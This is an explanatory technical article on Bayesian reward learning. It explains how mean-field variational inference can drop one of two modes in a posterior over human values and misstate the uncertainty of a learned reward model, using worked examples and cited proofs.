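# Mean-field variational inference and multimodal posteriors over human values: does a learned reward model look too certain?

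## What is a posterior over human values, and why is it approximated?

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses people's behavior to infer what they want, such as how they drive, which of two answers they pick, or when they reach for the stop button. The system learns a reward function, which scores every outcome or response, and then acts to get a high score. Most systems in use learn one reward function and treat it as correct. A Bayesian system instead assigns probabilities to many candidate reward functions and updates them as evidence comes in. The updated probability distribution is called the posterior.

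Much of the case for keeping the full posterior comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The second principle is the unusual one, and Russell argues that the uncertainty matters in practice wherever more evidence could still arrive. A machine that has already averaged the candidate objectives by probability, and simply pursues the average, has no reason to ask people about their preferences. Russell accepts that averaging is enough when nothing will ever resolve the uncertainty.

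*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as a way to put the three principles into practice. The method infers a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations of behaviour. This only works if the posterior fairly represents the evidence. If the computation discards an explanation that the evidence still supports, the machine does not really follow the second principle.

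### What a reward function can stand for

A reward function represents a person's values as numbers on a single scale. For a task that takes many steps, such as moving a robot across a building, R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. The total score for a whole course of behaviour is the sum of these scores, usually with later ones discounted. For a language model, r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x.

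This is a drastic simplification, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes what it leaves out. A sum of step-by-step scores cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the state records that someone made one. A single scale also cannot represent values that can't be compared. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. Scoring whole histories instead of single steps fixes the problem with promises, but it makes inference harder. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, the purchases fit a preference for apples, but they also fit a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

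A probability of 0.9 on a reward function means 0.9 within the set of reward functions the designer allowed. "A posterior over human values" is shorthand for a posterior over this limited set.

### Bayes' rule and two models of human choice

Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the human data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / ∫ P(D | R′) P(R′) dR′

The prior, P(R), is the probability of the candidate R before any data. The likelihood, P(D | R), is how probable the data would be if R were the person's reward function. The denominator, called the evidence, is the sum of the numerator over every candidate, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

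All the psychology sits in the likelihood. Somebody has to specify how a person with reward function R would behave, and two formulas dominate. For demonstrations, the usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R))

Here Q(s, a; R) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β measures rationality. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Multiplying the action probabilities over the steps of a demonstration gives its likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used this form and interpreted the parameter as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

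For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | R) = σ(β [R(A) − R(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses both formulas, adds others for ratings and emergency stops, and multiplies the likelihoods together so that every kind of feedback informs one reward function. Language-model developers mostly use comparisons alone and set β to 1. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to adjust a neural network until the observed choices are as probable as possible. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices.

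Both formulas treat human error as noise around the best choice, but real errors are often systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudgement of high and low probabilities. When the likelihood is wrong, even an exact posterior can put high probability on the wrong values, and a better approximation method will not fix that.

### Two explanations that survive

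Suppose a writing assistant has two hypotheses about its user, equally probable at the start. Under the first, the user cares about length, and a short answer earns 1.39 points more than a long one. Under the second, the user cares about wording, and an answer in plain words earns 1.39 points more than a technical one. (The number is the natural logarithm of 4. With β = 1, a gap of that size gives a choice probability of exactly 0.8.)

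The user now makes ten comparisons, each between a short, plain answer and a long, technical one, and picks the short, plain answer every time. Each choice had probability 0.8 under both the length hypothesis and the wording hypothesis. The likelihood of all ten choices is therefore 0.8 to the tenth power, about 0.107, under either hypothesis, so the posterior stays at 50:50.

The ten choices were still informative. A third hypothesis, that the user likes long answers, would have given each choice a probability of 0.2, so each choice would have cut its odds against either rival by a factor of four. After ten choices, those odds are about one to a million. The other two hypotheses each keep a substantial share of the posterior because they fit the data equally well.

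More comparisons of the original kind would not move the posterior, however many there were. The assistant needs to compare a short, technical answer with a long, plain one to separate the length hypothesis from the wording hypothesis. If the user picks the short one, that choice had probability 0.8 under the length hypothesis and 0.2 under the wording hypothesis, so the posterior moves to 80:20. A second such choice moves it to about 94:6. If the user then picks a long, plain answer, it returns to 80:20.

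In practice the candidates form a continuum, so a surviving hypothesis is a region of similar reward functions rather than a single point. If improbable reward functions separate two such regions, the posterior has two peaks, or modes. A path of probable reward functions between them would instead form one long ridge, which raises different concerns.

Ramachandran and Amir show how an expert's demonstrations can fit more than one goal. In their example, which has four states, the expert's action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert might want to be in any of those three states. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) call the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour inherently ill-posed, because the expert's behaviour might be optimal for infinitely many reward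 functions.

More demonstrations will reduce the part of this ambiguity that comes from having too few. Bajgar and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper that some ambiguity would remain even with an unlimited supply. Only another kind of evidence can reduce that remainder. Baur and colleagues make the same point about each type of feedback. For instance, demonstrations constrain rewards only along the expert's own path, and pressing a stop button marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would be better.

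### Uncertainty about one person, variation among many

The 50:50 posterior in the example describes uncertainty about one user, who has one of the two reward functions, but the assistant lacks the evidence to tell which. A 50:50 split can also describe a population in which half the people care about length and half about wording. A couple of well-chosen questions shift the posterior for the single user toward one reward function, whereas more questions to the population only make it clearer that the split is even.

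The literature mostly distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of evidence, from disagreement among people. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues treat several experts with different reward functions as a separate problem from one expert with an unknown reward function, and describe methods that sort demonstrations into clusters with one reward function each. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of predictions across an ensemble of value networks, and disagreement by the spread of several annotations of the same item. How a machine should weigh the interests of many people is a further question, which Russell lists as open.

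One person's inconsistency from day to day is also different from uncertainty about their values, and the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for it. A predicted choice probability of 0.5 may mean that the user is known to be indifferent or that the system has no information about what the user wants. A reward model that outputs a single score per response cannot distinguish the two. *RewardUQ* criticizes standard reward models for giving point predictions and neglecting the epistemic uncertainty that comes from training on finite data.

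### Why nobody computes the posterior exactly

With two hypotheses, the denominator in Bayes' rule has two terms. If the reward takes its own value in each of 16 states, with only ten possible levels per state, the denominator has 10^16 terms. For demonstrations, each term also takes a lot of computation, because Q(s, a; R) depends on optimal behaviour under R, which has to be found by solving a planning problem. Comparisons between finished responses need no planning, but a neural reward model can have billions of parameters, and the denominator becomes an integral over all of them. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exact inference over the reward as intractable even in the simplest setting.

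One way round is to draw samples from the posterior without ever writing it down. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this by exploiting the fact that the denominator is the same for every candidate and so cancels from ratios:

P(R₂ | D) / P(R₁ | D) = P(D | R₂) P(R₂) / [P(D | R₁) P(R₁)]

The algorithm starts at some reward function, proposes a neighbouring one, and divides the proposed function's posterior probability by the current one's. If this ratio is above one, the algorithm moves to the proposed function. If not, it moves with probability equal to the ratio. Repeated for long enough, this process visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the record of visits approximates the posterior, whatever its shape.

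The guarantee holds only in the limit, and each step takes computation. Ramachandran and Amir carried the current optimal policy along the chain, so that a small change in reward needed only a little replanning. Even so, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the planning problem may need solving thousands of times. The algorithm also rejects most large jumps, while small ones produce a string of near-duplicates. Bajgar and colleagues' method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and computes the reward that would produce them. This takes one application of the Bellman equation (which links the value of an action to its immediate reward and the value of what follows) instead of a planning run. ValueWalk made MCMC usable on some continuous problems, but it still scales poorly to high dimensions, which is the main reason researchers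 turn to variational inference.

### Variational inference and the mean-field family

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer picks a family of simple distributions q and searches it for the member closest to the posterior p. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in their review *Variational Inference*, set out the standard version, in which closeness means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

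KL(q||p) = E_q[ log q(R) − log p(R | D) ]

E_q denotes an average over reward functions drawn from q. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. For example, if p is the 50:50 posterior over length and wording, and q puts 99% on length and 1% on wording, KL(q||p) is about 0.64, while KL(p||q), which averages over the true posterior, is about 1.61. Variational inference usually minimises KL(q||p), often called the reverse KL divergence, which gives almost no weight to regions where q puts almost no probability.

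As it stands the formula is useless, because it contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. But Bayes' rule splits log p(R | D) into log p(D | R) + log p(R) − log p(D), and the intractable piece, log p(D), does not depend on q. Dropping it and flipping the sign leaves a quantity that a computer can estimate, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(D | R) ] − KL( q(R) || p(R) )

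The first term is large when q puts its probability on reward functions that explain the data. The second pulls q towards the prior. Rearranging gives log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL( q(R) || p(R | D) ). The left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Since log p(D) is unknown, we cannot tell from a well-converged ELBO how far q still is from the posterior.

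What remains is the choice of family, and the most common simple choice is the mean-field one:

q(x) = q1(x1) q2(x2) ... qd(xd)

The coordinates x1 to xd might be the rewards in d different states, or the d weights of a reward model. Under q, each coordinate has its own distribution and is independent of the others. A Gaussian over 1,000 coordinates with all its correlations needs 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances, while the mean-field version needs only 1,000 means and 1,000 variances. Baur and colleagues use a family of this kind. Their network outputs a mean and a variance for each pair of state and action, and the algorithm draws each reward independently.

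Requiring the factors to be Gaussian is a restriction beyond independence. Blei and colleagues explain that the product form alone can match the distribution of any single coordinate, whatever its shape, but cannot represent correlation between coordinates.

The writing assistant example shows the problem with using a product of separate distributions. Let x1 be the points its user gives for shortness and x2 the points for plain words. The posterior puts half its probability on (1.39, 0) and half on (0, 1.39). Taken separately, each coordinate is 0 or 1.39 with equal probability. Multiplying those two distributions spreads the probability evenly over four combinations, so half of it falls on a user who cares about both things or about neither, which matches neither of the assistant's two hypotheses. A product distribution can avoid these combinations only by putting all its probability on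 (1.39, 0) or all of it on (0, 1.39), which gives the other hypothesis zero probability.

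## Why does a mean-field approximation drop one of two modes?

A product distribution q can therefore fail the writing assistant in two ways, by giving probability to users whom the posterior rules out or by dropping one of the two hypotheses. Reverse KL divergence penalises the first mistake heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as the posterior probability of those users approaches zero. The penalty for dropping a hypothesis is modest and fixed.

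### The price of leaving a mode out

Write the posterior as a mixture, p = wP0 + (1 − w)P1. Here P0 and P1 are the distributions around the two peaks, and w is the share of the posterior that belongs to P0. Suppose the peaks are far apart and q equals P0 exactly, so that it ignores P1 altogether. Wherever q has any probability, P1 is close to zero, and p is therefore close to wP0. The divergence becomes

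KL(q||p) = E_q[ log P0 − log(wP0) ] = −log w

When w = 1/2, −log w is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that KL(q‖p) is at most −log w for this choice of q, wherever the modes lie. If P1 overlaps with P0, the overlap raises p where q has its mass, which lowers the divergence.

The formula includes neither the distance between the modes nor what the omitted reward functions would have the system do. If two rival hypotheses have the same posterior probability, the penalty for ignoring either is the same, even if one implies that the assistant should write twenty pages and the other that it should move a comma.

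The penalty for dropping a mode depends on the size of the mode that q keeps. It is 0.11 nats if that mode holds 90% of the posterior, 2.3 if it holds 10%, and 4.6 if it holds 1%. Keeping the largest mode therefore normally gives the smallest penalty, but the penalty is still finite if q keeps a smaller one.

For the earlier 99:1 approximation to the 50:50 posterior, KL(q||p) was 0.64 and KL(p||q) was 1.61. As the 1% shrinks to zero, KL(q||p) approaches 0.69, but KL(p||q) grows without limit because it averages over the true posterior, which gives half its probability to the hypothesis that q drops.

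### What the alternatives cost

Dropping a mode incurs a small penalty, but a mean-field approximation would still keep both modes if doing so incurred a smaller one. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a posterior over two coordinates with equal modes at (−m, −m) and (m, m). Each mode is a Gaussian with unit variance and no correlation, so a product distribution can match either one perfectly, and the only difficulty is representing both at once.

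One way to try is a broad Gaussian centred on zero that stretches over both modes. If it has standard deviation s in each coordinate, its cost is

KL(q||p) = s² − 1 − 2 log s + m² − E[ log cosh(√2 m s Z) ]

where Z is a standard normal variable. The best value of s is about 1.3 at m = 1, 1.7 at m = 2 and 2.1 at m = 3. Another way is to give each coordinate its true distribution, with one peak at −m and another at m, and to multiply the two. Working out the costs in nats gives:

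| Approximation | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mode only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Broad Gaussian over both | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Product of two-peaked distributions | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

At m = 1 the modes overlap so much that the posterior is nearly a single lump, and the broad Gaussian fits better than one that keeps a single mode. Above about m = 1.4, dropping a mode gives a smaller penalty than covering both. By m = 3 the penalty for the broad Gaussian is 4.5 nats, roughly the same as for keeping only a mode that held 1% of the posterior.

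The approximation drops a mode because the broad Gaussian that would cover both puts probability where the posterior density is very low. The broad Gaussian peaks at the origin, where the posterior density at m = 3 is about 1/4,000 of its height at either mode. It is also round, so it extends as far towards (3, −3) as towards (3, 3), and at (3, −3) the posterior density is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its height at either mode.

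The product of two-peaked distributions is an even worse approximation, although each factor exactly matches the posterior's marginal. It places a quarter of its probability at each of the corners (3, 3), (−3, −3), (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Half of its probability is therefore in two corners where the posterior has almost none, which is the same problem as in the writing assistant example.

Adding coordinates raises the KL divergence for a broad Gaussian that covers both modes, but not for a Gaussian that covers only one. With two coordinates and modes at −1 and 1 in each (m = 1), the broad Gaussian had the lowest divergence. With ten such coordinates, the best broad Gaussian has a divergence of about 2.9 nats, against 0.69 for a Gaussian on a single mode. Two hypotheses that differ only moderately in each coordinate can still be far apart overall, and a factorised Gaussian has to widen in every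 coordinate to cover both.

### The older account of mode-seeking

Reverse KL's tendency to fit a single mode was described in textbooks long before anyone proved a general result about it. David MacKay's 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* contains an exercise on a four-by-four probability table. Half of the probability is spread evenly over a two-by-two block in one corner, and each of the two remaining cells on the diagonal through that block has a quarter. Every other cell is zero.

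KL(q||p) has three minima for this table, one for each separate region of nonzero probability. By the −log w rule, the divergence is 0.69 nats for the block and 1.39 nats for each of the single cells. Multiplying the exact row and column distributions gives every cell a probability of 1/16, including the ten cells where p is zero, so KL(q||p) is infinite for that approximation.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005). Minka calls KL(q||p) exclusive, because minimising it can exclude parts of p, and zero-forcing, because q has to be zero wherever p is. He calls KL(p||q) inclusive. Both belong to a larger family of divergences, and Minka used several members of it to fit a single Gaussian to a distribution with one tall, narrow peak and one short, wide peak. At the exclusive extreme, the best fit covered only the peak with more total probability,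 which need not be the taller one. The method may therefore miss the single most probable reward function, since a sharp peak can hold very little of the posterior probability.

In his smallest example, a binary variable x equals 1 with probability 3/4, and a second variable y always equals x. Minimising the inclusive divergence over product distributions gives x and y the right individual probabilities but treats them as independent. As a result, 3/8 of the probability falls on cases where x and y differ, which cannot happen. It also makes x = y = 1 nine times as probable as x = y = 0, when the true ratio is three. Mean-field inference instead puts all the probability on x = y = 1.

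Minka concludes that neither answer is inherently superior, since one preserves the zeros of the distribution and the other preserves the probabilities of the single variables. This is a fair defence of the method if an assistant needs one coherent picture of its user, because a picture that fits the evidence is better than a blend that fits no possible user. The defence fails if the assistant then uses q to judge how sure it should be.

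Minka points out that if x were the only variable, mean-field inference would report its probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 exactly. Adding y makes the approximation certain that x = 1, even though y only repeats the information in x.

These examples rely on exact zeros, but the effect doesn't. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* works through two linked binary variables that differ with some small probability Δ. Each variable, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If ρ is the probability that the mean-field approximation gives to the value 1, the same for both variables, then at a solution

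ρ = 1 / (1 + (Δ / (1 − Δ))^(2ρ − 1))

The correct answer, ρ = 1/2, always satisfies this equation. When Δ falls below about 0.12, two more solutions appear, one on each side of 1/2, and these become the minima. They are about 0.92 and 0.08 at Δ = 0.05, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at Δ = 0.01. As the link strengthens, the symmetry breaks suddenly, and the false confidence then grows smoothly towards certainty.

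In *Approximating Posterior Distributions in Belief Networks using Mixtures*, Bishop, Lawrence and colleagues attributed the problem to the family of distributions. They described the mean-field distribution as "factorial and hence unimodal" and proposed mixtures as a richer class of approximation. Their description is accurate for a product of Gaussians but not for every product, because a factor of unrestricted shape can itself have two peaks, as the table above showed. A general explanation therefore has to identify which pairs of modes a product of unrestricted factors cannot represent.

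### A proof for separated modes

Sheng and colleagues answer this by defining separation in terms of the coordinates. Two distributions P0 and P1 are ε-separated if there are two different coordinates, each with a threshold, such that P0 puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on one side of both thresholds and P1 puts at least 1 − ε on the opposite side of both. P0's side can be above one threshold and below the other. In the writing assistant example, with both thresholds at 0.7 points, the length hypothesis puts all its probability above the threshold for shortness and below the one for plain words, and the wording hypothesis does the reverse, so ε is zero.

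When ε is zero, the proof takes only a few lines. The two thresholds divide the space into four corners. The posterior occupies two opposite corners, say low-low and high-high, and is zero in the other two. Suppose q had some probability in both occupied corners:

1. Because q reaches high-high, its factor for the first coordinate has some probability above the threshold.
2. Because q reaches low-low, its factor for the second coordinate has some probability below the threshold.
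3. The coordinates are independent under q, so the probability of the high-low corner is at least the product of those two numbers, which is positive.
4. The posterior is zero in the high-low corner, so KL(q||p) is infinite.

Only a product that stays inside one occupied corner can have a finite KL divergence from the posterior. The best product must therefore lie entirely in one corner, and it is the best approximation to P0 alone or to P1 alone. This is true regardless of the shape of the factors or how good the optimiser is.

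Real posteriors rarely have exact zeros, so the main theorem covers small positive ε. Its proof quantifies each of the steps above. Let c be the probability that q gives to whichever of the two occupied corners it favours less. Because q is a product, it must put at least 2√c(1 − √c) of its probability in the two nearly empty corners. For example, if q keeps 10% in the less favoured corner, it must put at least 43% in the nearly empty ones.

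If the approximation places probability δ in a region where the posterior has at most ε, its KL divergence from the posterior is at least δ log(1/ε) − log 2. For δ = 0.43 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 1.3 nats. If the posterior's modes have equal weight and each is itself a product, an approximation that drops one has a divergence of at most 0.69 nats, so the approximation that keeps 10% of its probability on the second mode cannot be the best one.

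The general bound comes from making the same comparison with every value of c. Let b be log 2 plus the lowest cost that any product achieves, and let t = b / log(1/ε). Provided t is at most 1/2, the less favoured corner receives at most

(1 − t − √(1 − 2t)) / 2

If the two modes are equal and each is a product distribution, b is at most 1.39 and the theorem applies when ε ≤ 1/16. At ε = 0.01, q puts at most about 3.4% of its mass on the less favoured corner, although that corner holds about half of the posterior mass. At ε = 10⁻⁶, q puts at most 0.3% there.

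For the Gaussian modes at (−m, −m) and (m, m), ε is 1 − Φ(m)², where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m. At m = 3 this gives ε = 0.0027 and a limit of 1.8%. At m = 2 the limit rises to 11%, and at m = 1 the theorem does not apply. These limits are loose. At m = 3, a unit-variance Gaussian centered on one mode puts only about two millionths of its probability in the other mode's corner. The theorem shows that no product avoids the collapse, however flexible its factors, but the collapse in a given case can be far greater than the bound suggests.

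A better optimiser would not remove the problem, because the result holds for the best possible product distribution. Poor optimisation can also cause mode collapse. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) found mode collapse in families rich enough to represent every mode, in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*.

Sheng and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of modes, K, if every pair is separated in two coordinates. The same mechanism applies to each pair. If q gives probability to two modes, swapping one coordinate between them produces a combination that belongs to no mode, and q must give that combination some probability too because it treats the coordinates as independent.

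The theorem limits the total probability that q can place on all the modes except the one where it places the most. With three equal product-shaped modes and an ε of one in a million, the other two together get at most about 1.1%, although their true share is two thirds. The requirement on ε becomes stricter as the number of modes, K, grows. With ten equal modes, an ε of one in a million is too large for the theorem to apply. With an ε of one in a billion, the other nine together get at most about 8% instead of 90%.

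### How 51:49 becomes 100:0

To find which mode the best product lies on, let A0 be the lowest divergence from any product to P0, and A1 the lowest divergence from any product to P1. Each measures how badly the best-fitting product matches the shape of that mode, and is zero when the mode is itself a product. When the modes are fully separated, the lowest divergence from a product to the whole posterior is A0 − log w if the product lies on P0, and A1 − log(1 − w) if it lies on P1.

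Suppose each mode is a product distribution and the posterior probability is split 51:49 between them. Keeping only the larger mode gives a KL divergence of 0.673 nats, and keeping only the smaller gives 0.713. Although the difference is only 0.04 nats, the best approximation puts all the probability on the larger mode. If the split moves to 49:51, the best approximation puts it all on the other mode. At exactly 50:50, two approximations are equally good, and each leaves out half the posterior.

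Sheng and colleagues prove that this jump occurs and compare it to a phase transition in physics, where a small change in conditions makes a system settle into one of two states. For a learned reward function, that change could be a tiny amount of evidence. Moving the odds from 49:51 to 51:49 only requires multiplying them by about 1.08, whereas a single well-chosen comparison in the writing assistant example multiplied them by four. So evidence much weaker than one such comparison could switch the reported posterior from certainty about one hypothesis to certainty about the other.

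That describes a search that always finds the best product. An actual search usually moves downhill from its starting point, and the objective has a separate valley for each mode. Sheng and colleagues observed this in their Gaussian example at m = 3, where the fitted approximation landed on one mode or the other depending on the initialisation. A search that starts near the 49% mode can therefore stay there and return 0:100. The values the system attributes to the person then depend on an arbitrary starting point, and the resulting q doesn't show that the two modes had nearly equal weight.

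The larger mode does not always win, even with a perfect search. Setting the two costs equal gives the weight at which the best approximation switches:

w* = exp(A0) / (exp(A0) + exp(A1))

When a product distribution fits both modes equally well, w* is one half. Suppose P0 is a Gaussian over two coordinates with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, while P1 has no correlation. The best product approximation to P0 has a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, while a product can match P1 exactly, so w* is about 0.70. Mean-field inference would therefore drop P0 even if it held 69% of the posterior and P1 held only 31%. Minka's observation that the mode with the most mass survives holds reliably only when the approximating family fits the modes about equally well.

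### The choice of coordinates

All of these proofs require the two modes to differ in at least two coordinates. If they differ in only one, there are no mixed corners, so a product with flexible factors can represent both modes. Sheng and colleagues tested this case with modes at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), holding 40% and 60% of the probability. Mean-field inference recovered the correct distribution as the product of a two-peaked factor for the first coordinate and a single-peaked factor for the second.

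In another experiment, mean-field inference kept only one of two equal modes at (−2.5, −1.5) and (2, 1), which differ in both coordinates. The theorem does not cover this case because the separation in the second coordinate is small enough that ε is above 1/16. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary for collapse.

Whether two modes differ in one coordinate or in several depends on the choice of coordinates. The Gaussian modes at (−m, −m) and (m, m) lie on a diagonal. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees so that the first runs along this diagonal, the modes sit at −√2m and √2m on the first axis and at zero on the second. The posterior is the same as before, but it is now exactly a product, so the best mean-field approximation in the new coordinates matches it exactly at every value of m. Sheng and colleagues use this fact in a remedy called rotational variational inference, which fits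 the rotation together with the factors.

An equally simple fix works for the writing assistant. The designer can replace its two coordinates, the points for shortness and the points for plain words, with their sum and their difference. The sum is 1.39 under both hypotheses, while the difference is 1.39 under the length hypothesis and −1.39 under the wording hypothesis. Now only one coordinate varies, so a product distribution can give each hypothesis its correct probability of one half. The ten choices and the posterior are unchanged; the designer has only asked how much more the user cares about length than wording, instead of asking about each separately.

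Mode collapse therefore depends partly on the parameterisation, which makes it harder to judge a system's uncertainty from its output. Two teams with the same data, prior and model of human choice could report an even split and near-certainty respectively if they used different coordinates. Good coordinates are also hard to choose in advance, because the choice depends on where the modes are, and a designer who knew that would have less need for the approximation.

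The way out also requires factors that can have two peaks, and Gaussian factors can't. Consider equal unit-variance modes at −m and m in a single coordinate. A Gaussian can still either stretch over both modes or drop one. Stretching now gives a smaller KL divergence than before, because the Gaussian has to widen in only one direction. It is the better option until m reaches about 2.8, after which dropping a mode gives the lower divergence. At m = 3, the divergence is 0.84 nats for stretching and 0.69 for dropping.

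A Gaussian fitted to one mode loses the other hypothesis, and a Gaussian stretched over both modes doesn't keep them separate. The stretched Gaussian peaks midway between the modes, so it gives the highest probability to a reward function that is improbable under the posterior. With independent Gaussian factors, as in the reward-learning method of Baur and colleagues, the approximation has a single peak whatever the shape of the posterior, and changing coordinates can't add a second.

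## Does mean-field inference always understate uncertainty?

Mean-field inference has a reputation for overconfidence, partly because it can miss whole modes of the posterior. Even when the posterior has a single peak, it ignores the correlations between reward weights, so each weight taken alone looks better known than it is. But ignoring these correlations can also make predictions about familiar kinds of response too uncertain.

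Suppose the writing assistant's user may put any weight x1 on shortness and any weight x2 on plain words, with a Gaussian prior on each. The assistant still sees only choices between short, plain answers and long, technical ones. Each choice is evidence only about the sum x1 + x2, so a high value for one weight fits the data as long as the other is low. The posterior is therefore a long ridge with one peak, and the two weights are negatively correlated.

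### The Gaussian solution

Let the posterior p be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix V, and write Λ for the inverse of V, known as the precision matrix. Let q be a product of Gaussians with means m_i and variances s_i. Then

KL(q||p) = ½ (μ − m)ᵀ Λ (μ − m) + ½ Σ_i [ Λ_ii s_i − log s_i ] + constant

The first term is zero when m equals μ and positive otherwise, so the best approximation has exactly the right mean. Each variance appears in a term of its own, and the derivative of that term is zero when

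s_i = 1 / Λ_ii

For a Gaussian, mean-field inference gives each weight the variance s_i = 1/Λ_ii, which is the variance it would still have if we knew the exact value of every other weight. Knowing the other weights can't widen a Gaussian, so s_i never exceeds the true variance V_ii. Margossian and Saul (2023) prove this in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, and also prove that at least one variance is strictly too small whenever the weights are correlated.

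### Two weights that trade off

Suppose the assistant's prior variance is 1.90 for each weight, and that after a number of choices both posterior variances are 1 and the correlation is −0.9. The matrices are

V = [ 1, −0.9 ; −0.9, 1 ]  and  Λ = (1/0.19) × [ 1, 0.9 ; 0.9, 1 ]

Both diagonal entries of Λ are 1/0.19, so mean-field inference gives each weight a variance of 0.19. Because q also treats the weights as uncorrelated, its variance is 0.19 in every direction. The exact posterior has a variance of 0.10 along (1, 1), the direction the choices gave information about, and 1.90 along (1, −1), where they left the prior unchanged. Mean-field inference therefore nearly doubles the variance along (1, 1) and understates it tenfold along (1, −1).

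A different divergence would move the error around without removing it. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that a factorised approximation to a correlated posterior can match at most one of three things: the variances of the coordinates, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. Reverse KL matches the precisions, and KL(p||q) matches the variances. For a Gaussian posterior, some divergence between those two matches the determinant. In the example, the options work out as follows:

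| | Variance of each weight | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Precisions matched (mean-field) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Determinant matched | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Variances matched | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three approximations are too wide along (1, 1) and too narrow along (1, −1). Changing the coordinates helps, as it did with separated modes. The sum and the difference of the weights are uncorrelated here, so a product of Gaussians over those two quantities fits the posterior exactly.

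### How far the weights shrink

With more weights, mean-field inference can understate the variances more even as the KL divergence per coordinate falls, so a small divergence per coordinate doesn't guarantee that the variances are close to correct. Margossian and Saul study n coordinates with the same positive correlation ε between every pair. As n grows, each mean-field variance approaches 1 − ε times the true one. With ε = 0.9, their formula gives 19% of the true variance for two coordinates, 11% for ten and 10% for a hundred, while the KL divergence per coordinate falls from 0.42 nats to 0.17 and then to 0.03.

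In ordinary regression, mean-field inference understates uncertainty when features are correlated. An experiment in *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) used 1,000 observations and ten features. With uncorrelated features, the approximation did not visibly understate uncertainty. When the correlation parameter was 0.95, the approximate standard deviation of one coefficient was about a quarter of the true one, and 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

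Outside the Gaussian case, mean-field inference tends to understate variances but is not guaranteed to. Margossian and Saul fitted factorised Gaussians to six other distributions. Five were posteriors from applied statistics, whose true variances they estimated with long MCMC runs. The approximation understated the variances on average in all six, but it overstated some individual variances in a model of test-preparation programmes at eight schools.

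### Why familiar predictions come out too uncertain

A system that acts on a reward function usually needs the reward of a whole response, or the difference in reward between two responses, rather than a single weight. Both quantities combine many weights. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how mean-field inference affects the variance of such combined predictions in Bayesian linear regression.

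Their model is y = θᵀx + noise, where x is an input with P features and θ holds the P weights. They assume Gaussian noise with known variance σ² and a spherical prior, under which the weights are independent and each has variance 1/α. The posterior is then exactly Gaussian. The predicted value at x has variance xᵀVx under the exact posterior and xᵀSx under the mean-field posterior, where S is the diagonal matrix of the variances s_i.

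If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the mean-field variance is too small on average. But Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the P principal axes of the exact posterior, is always exactly 1. The P ratios add up to the trace of ΛS, which is the sum of the products Λ_ii s_i, and each product equals 1 in the Gaussian solution. So if mean-field inference understates the variance along some axes, it must overstate it along others. In the two-weight example the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, which average 1.

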